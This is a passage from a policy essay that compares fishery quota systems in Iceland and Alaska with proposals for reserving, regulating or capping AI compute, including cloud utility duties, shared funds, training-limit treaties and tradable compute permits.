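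Two Icelandic fishermen without quota complained to the United Nations after the government refused to give them any and told them to get it from existing holders. In 2007 a majority of the UN Human Rights Committee found that the system discriminated against them. The majority accepted that past catches had been a reasonable basis for the initial allocation, but objected to making the rights permanent, which let people who stopped fishing sell or lease them instead of returning them for others to use. The decision was not legally binding, but in 2009 Iceland opened a summer fishery near the coast in which small boats need no quota.

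### Alaska's share for coastal villages

Regulators took a different approach in the Bering Sea pollock fishery, one of the largest in the world. Large ships, many of them based in Seattle, caught most of the fish, while the mainly Alaska Native villages on the coast were poor and had almost no part in the fishery. The villages could not have qualified for quota based on past catches or afforded to buy it. In 1992 regulators set aside 7.5% of the pollock for these villages, and Congress raised the share to 10% in 1998. The programme, called Community Development Quota, also covers crab, halibut and other fish.

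The villages get their share of the catch limit first. If the limit is 1 million tonnes of pollock, the villages get 100,000 and the other companies divide the remaining 900,000. Their share therefore doesn't depend on what incumbents give up, unlike the pool of airport slots. Sixty-five villages take part through six non-profit groups, which can lease out a year's catch but can't sell the underlying right.

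At first, the groups mostly leased their quotas to the established companies for royalties and some jobs, much as American schools did with their radio frequencies. But the groups used part of the income to buy shares in fishing companies and ships. They have also paid for scholarships, job training, docks and local fish plants. Nobody knows exactly how much richer the programme has made the villages, because no similar group of villages went without it.

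The programme's boundaries have caused resentment. A village generally has to lie within 50 nautical miles of the Bering Sea coast, so poor villages further up the rivers get nothing. Some of them depend on salmon, which pollock nets catch by accident. The coastal groups own part of the pollock fleet, so they can lose money if limits on this salmon catch are tightened, even though many of their residents eat salmon too.

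Critics also question how the groups share the fish among themselves. Alaska originally recommended each group's share after comparing their development plans. In 2006 Congress largely fixed the shares at their existing levels, which is a form of grandfathering. One group with six villages has 14% of the villages' pollock, while another with 20 villages has 24%, about half as much per village. Fixed shares let the groups borrow and plan, but they reduced the state's power to reward a group that served its villages well. Residents have complained about executives' pay and about how few of the jobs are in the villages.

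Villages further south, on the Gulf of Alaska, had no reserved share. In 2004 regulators let many of them buy halibut and sablefish quota through community organisations, but gave them no money to buy it with. Very few have bought any. A village would have to borrow the full market price and repay it from the catch, while competing with fishermen who had received their first quota free.

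## Proposals to reserve or regulate privately owned compute

Alaska's villages could get a tenth of the pollock because the government already controlled who could fish. Governments don't have that kind of control over compute. Companies buy chips with their own money and rent them to whomever they choose. A government that wants to help newcomers or safety researchers therefore has to place duties on the owners, bargain with them or pay them. A few proposals would go further and cap the total amount of compute, which would make it much more like a fishery.

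### How compute differs from slots, spectrum and permits

The US government struggled to take landing slots back from airlines that had paid for them, even though a slot is only a permission. Chip owners have a stronger claim, and they could seek compensation under the US Constitution if the government seized their chips or made them rent chips out below cost.

The supply of compute also grows much faster. If the world's AI compute triples in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, about two-thirds of the compute in use at the end of the year will be new. A reserve that applied only to new data centres would therefore soon cover most of the market, without taking chips from existing customers. But a shortage can end before a law takes effect, and rents for the newest chips were falling by late 2026.

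A chip falls behind newer ones within a few years, whereas a radio frequency is just as useful after twenty. A reserve with a fixed number of chips loses its share of total compute even faster than the chips age. If total compute triples every year, that share falls by almost 90% in two years. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute "to date" had this weakness. Reserving a percentage of current computing power would avoid it.

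Clusters are not interchangeable either. An emission permit covers a tonne emitted by any power plant, but a hundred separate servers can't replace a hundred linked ones for training a large model.

Finally, customers can rent computing power abroad. A British start-up can use chips in Texas, whereas an airline flying to London can't land there instead of at Heathrow. Renting abroad helps customers get around a local shortage, but cloud companies can also avoid a costly national rule by building elsewhere.

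### A duty to serve all customers

In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Sitaraman and Narechania (2023) propose regulating cloud companies somewhat like railways or telephone networks. A cloud company would have to accept all customers at uniform, published prices, and could not favour its own products over its customers'. Companies that design and make chips would also have to treat buyers equally while chips are scarce. In the United States, this would probably require a new law.

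The case for such a law is that a few companies control much of the market. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Ramzanali, 2025) puts Amazon's share of cloud revenue at 29%, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. All three develop AI models or have invested in AI labs, so they have a reason to put some customers first.

The closest precedent among the earlier cases is Britain's attempt to make mobile companies offer newcomers roaming at a regulated price.

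Uniform prices would have stopped SpaceX from charging small renters more than large ones in 2026. But equal treatment doesn't determine who gets the chips when there are too few. If the provider with 1,000 chips in the earlier example had to charge everyone $4 an hour and cut all orders by the same proportion, the university would drop out because it can pay only $2. The remaining customers want 1,500 chips and would get two-thirds of their orders, so the labs would share 800, the start-ups would get 133 and the evaluator would get 67.

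The labs can easily game this rule by inflating their orders. If each doubles its order to 1,200 chips, the start-ups get only 74 and the evaluator 37. The labs risk little by doing this, as long as they pay only for the chips they receive. The provider could also impose a three-year minimum contract on everyone, which would apply the same terms to all customers but shut out the evaluator. A useful law would therefore have to cover contract terms as well as prices, and allow discounts for universities.

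The strongest objection is that the duty would reduce investment. Discourse Magazine argues that new rules should not limit cloud companies' ability to grow and innovate. This risk is greatest for neoclouds, which borrow against contracts that promise a whole data centre to one lab. If they had to keep capacity available to all customers, lenders might finance fewer chips, and small customers could end up with less computing power.

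Sitaraman and Narechania point out that utility regulators usually let companies earn a reasonable return. A government could also exempt the neoclouds and regulate only the three largest cloud companies, but that would not cover some of the companies that refused to rent out single servers in the spring of 2026.

A stricter alternative would ban cloud companies from also developing AI models. This is easier to enforce, since a regulator only has to check which businesses a company is in. But neoclouds mostly don't develop models, and they still prefer large labs as customers. The ban would stop a cloud company from favouring its own lab, but it wouldn't make small customers more attractive.

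Separating the businesses could also make the technology worse. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compare this question to a past dispute over cable broadband. Some people wanted cable companies to open their wires to rival internet providers, while others said good service required one company to control both the wires and the service. Narechania and Sitaraman think the answer is uncertain for AI, partly because companies can use technical arguments to defend their profits. They would give a regulator expert staff and the power to collect technical information.

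### Ties between cloud companies and AI labs

Competition authorities already have some power over deals between cloud companies and labs, but have mostly used it to investigate. In January 2025, FTC staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, in which the labs had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. Britain's competition authority reviewed the same three partnerships and decided that none qualified for a merger investigation. American, British and EU authorities have also issued a joint statement on competition in AI.

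The EU's Digital Markets Act is a more direct tool. It places extra duties on companies that the EU designates as "gatekeepers". The act covers cloud services, but as of June 2026 the EU had not designated any gatekeepers for them, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). In November 2025 the Commission opened two investigations into whether certain providers should be gatekeepers for cloud services, and a third into whether the act can deal with unfair practices in the cloud market. The EU's Data Act makes it easier to switch between cloud providers, but that is little help when every provider has sold out.

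This approach most resembles the conditions placed on airline mergers, which transferred 138 airport slots in one settlement. An authority could require a cloud company to release computing capacity before it buys a lab or a competitor. But the authority can impose that condition only if there is a merger, and the British authority did not find one.

Breaking up the partnerships could also hurt newcomers. Anthropic, for example, was a newcomer that grew with money and chips from Amazon and Google. Critics of the partnerships could reply that authorities need only cancel the exclusive terms, not the investment. Canceling those terms would help the next large lab more than a university or an evaluator, because even in a perfectly competitive market, a cloud company may sell to the highest bidder.

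### Capacity in return for land, power or subsidies

Governments have more leverage when companies want something from them. Anthropic has asked the US government for faster permits and the option to build data centres on federal land. *Establishing Special Compute Zones* also calls for faster environmental permits and help for new kinds of power plant. In return, a government could require a share of the computing power for universities and evaluators. Sitaraman and Narechania suggest more generally that governments consider competition when they subsidise an industry or buy from it. A company that dislikes the terms can turn down the help, so the government doesn't need new power over private property.

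The bargain would resemble FirstNet, in which AT&T gave emergency services priority in return for frequencies and cash. If a company built a 100-megawatt data centre with 48,000 chips and reserved 2% of them, the 960 reserved chips would be more than three times as many as Utah's new research machine has. Renting them out at $5 an hour each would bring in about $42 million a year, or $210 million over five years. The whole data centre would earn that much in about five weeks. If faster permits let the company switch on its chips more than five weeks earlier, it could make more money overall even if it charged nothing for the reserved chips.

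The main objection is that reserved chips may stand idle. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* explains that AI chips cost far more than the electricity they use, so data centres have to run them around the clock. Switching off unused chips saves little. Leaving the 960 chips idle half the time would waste $21 million a year.

Priority access, as on FirstNet, would reduce this waste. But the government, not the company, should decide who qualifies, because AT&T's records on FirstNet users are weak and DISH used small partners to claim discounts.

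The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, would give European governments several chances to make such bargains. It would support "strategic" data-centre projects that are especially innovative or sustainable, or that spread capacity more evenly across the EU. It would also use public purchasing to create opportunities for smaller European cloud companies. A related reform would let countries consider how ready a project is when they allocate grid connections, instead of serving whoever applied first. Governments could add access for researchers to these criteria.

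However, none of the act's four stated aims is to reserve compute for researchers or small developers. It mainly addresses Europe's dependence on foreign companies. Three non-European companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, while European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, or 17% to 25% growth a year. This is far slower than the growth Epoch AI expects in the world's AI compute, though newer chips also get more computing out of each data centre.

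Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* argues that restricting access to foreign clouds would leave European developers with fewer options when they are already short of chips. The Commission answers that a foreign provider or government could cut European users off. Both concerns are reasonable, but the shortage is probably the greater risk for a small developer with no sensitive data.

### Donated credits and a shared fund

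Donated credits require no new law, so companies can provide them within days rather than the years a law takes. AI companies already contribute computing power to NAIRR and give METR free tokens. Like the roaming that BT and Vodafone offered voluntarily, these donations help newcomers on terms that the owner chooses. A company can stop donating when chips become scarce, and researchers who learn to use its cloud may find it hard to switch to another.

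A shared fund would make researchers less dependent on any single donor. Companies would contribute to it, and an independent board would decide who gets the money. The EU's Innovation Fund is similar, using revenue from emission permits to fund grants for new technology. Just 1% of what Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX each month from December would be $31 million, slightly more than Congress gave NAIRR for the whole of 2026.

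A fund could also rent chips for evaluators who are shut out by minimum contracts. It could rent 100 chips for a year at $5 per chip per hour, or $4.4 million in total, and give 26 evaluators two weeks each, at $168,000 per evaluator. Several evaluators may need the chips in the same week because a new model is about to come out, so the fund would need some spare capacity and a way to sublet it.

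Companies have a reason to let their competitors pay, so a voluntary fund might stay small. A government could require them to contribute instead. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys possible taxes on compute and tokens, though as ways to reduce inequality. A levy of 1% would rarely justify moving a data centre abroad to avoid it. A bigger limitation is that money doesn't buy access to an unreleased model. The EU's code of practice is meant to secure that access.

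### Treaties that limit training

Some proposals would limit compute by law because their supporters fear that AI is advancing too fast to control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that would begin with the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit that some open-weight models have already exceeded. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

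Small users would keep a good deal of freedom. At 40% of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. An academic could retrain a small model without asking permission, and an evaluator could rent more chips in a monitored data centre. Since everyone faces the same thresholds, the treaty doesn't have to divide up a total or address grandfathering.

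Limits on compute may not be enough to achieve the treaty's purpose. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much compute past improvements in AI methods had needed and concluded that caps alone would probably not slow such improvements dramatically. This finding is encouraging for researchers with few chips, but it is also why Scher and colleagues propose banning some research outright. That ban could affect academics far more than the limit on chips would.

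### A cap with permits that companies can trade

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a proposal to delay AI far more capable than people until 2040. The United States and China would cap each year's production of AI chips and robots at four times the previous year's, according to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*. Companies would need tradable permits for their chips. The government would use the proceeds from the permits to pay citizens a dividend, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

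The cap would have no effect if chip production grew at the rate Epoch AI expects for the world's AI compute in 2026. It would start to matter only if AI and robots began to speed up their own production, as the plan predicts.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a different system, meant to save energy and help smaller companies. It would cover only the use of finished models, because they think a cap on training would harm research. Each large company would get free allowances equal to the amount of computing it does multiplied by a benchmark for energy per operation, much as European factories get free emission permits. A company with efficient chips could sell its spare allowances.

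In their model, each unit of computing costs a company *a*, and an allowance for it trades at *b*. The benefit of extra computing shrinks as the company uses more, at a rate that depends on *k*. The company uses (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) units if it doesn't need allowances and (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)) if it does. If *k* is 1 and allowances double the cost of computing, the company uses 29% less. Neither formula includes the number of free allowances the company receives, so that number doesn't affect how much computing it uses, and the independence property holds.

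But the model treats free allowances as fixed, whereas under the proposal a company that doubles its computing eventually gets twice as many. The system therefore encourages efficient chips without really capping compute. It might not help small companies either. Newer chips generally do more work per watt, and the largest labs can usually get them first, so a start-up with old H100s could end up buying allowances from its biggest competitors.

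### Who would get the first permits

Of these proposals, only a true cap would let governments grandfather compute in the strict sense, by giving companies permits in proportion to the chips they already had. Suppose a country has 10 million AI chips. Two labs hold 2 million and other companies hold the rest, while newcomers and public-interest users have none. The government lets the total triple, so it has to issue permits for another 20 million chips. The table shows what newcomers and public-interest users could get if the remaining permits went to existing owners in proportion to their holdings.

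| Rule for the new permits | Two labs | Other owners | Newcomers and public-interest users | Their share of all 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All by past holdings | 4 million | 16 million | 0 | 0% |
| 2.8% held back for sale, as with sulphur dioxide | 3.9 million | 15.6 million | Up to 0.56 million | Up to 1.9% |
| 10% reserved, as for Alaska's villages | 3.6 million | 14.4 million | 2 million | 6.7% |
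| Half for newcomers, as with airport slots | 2 million | 8 million | Up to 10 million | Up to 33% |

Growth makes the reserves much larger than they would be at a full airport, and existing owners keep every chip they have. But free permits would still give them a large windfall. If a permit traded at $10,000, the two labs would receive permits worth $40 billion under the first rule. Companies would also rush to buy chips before the government counted them.

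Plan A avoids this gift by charging for the permits, but a sale without a reserve would do little for a university, which would have to pay the permit price on top of the rent. A cap meant to make AI safer could therefore make safety research more expensive. The government could exempt small clusters or reserve permits for research. It would also have to stop the holders from selling their permits, or many might end up with the labs, just as the slots from the 1986 lottery ended up with other airlines. Alaska's village groups are a better model because they can't sell their underlying right.

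Countries would argue over the starting point too. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the robot cap will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, and finds no obvious way to balance the interests of the United States and China. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to a limit based on the number of robots each country already had. With AI chips their positions would probably reverse, because the United States has more chips and China has more people.

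Séb Krier, who works at an AI lab, objects that Plan A would create "state-administered scarcity rents". He says that using a cap to spread AI more widely is like "calling rent control a housing-supply policy". In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the plan's supporters reply that they looked for market-based solutions, and one of them describes tradable permits as close to the most libertarian way to regulate. Their reply addresses the charge of central planning better than the charge of scarcity, because a cap makes chips scarce on purpose. The cap is worth having only if slower progress brings enough safety to justify that scarcity.

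Enforcement is the other main difficulty. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals rely on tools such as meters built into chips, which are not yet good enough for governments to depend on. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is more optimistic. Rodriguez and Cox report his estimates that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that monitoring equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new one. Counting chips is also easier than checking what they do, so a cap on ownership could start before the meters are ready.

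Kokotajlo also suggests a simpler limit that one country could adopt alone, requiring AI companies to use, for example, 80% of their compute for customers and only 20% for research and development. This would slow the development of new models but could also leave safety teams with less compute. Suppose a lab now uses 73% of its compute for research and development, and 6% of that for safety, so that safety research gets 4.4% of the total. Under the limit, safety research would need 22% of the research and development compute to keep the same share of the total. The rule would therefore have to exempt safety research or guarantee it a minimum.
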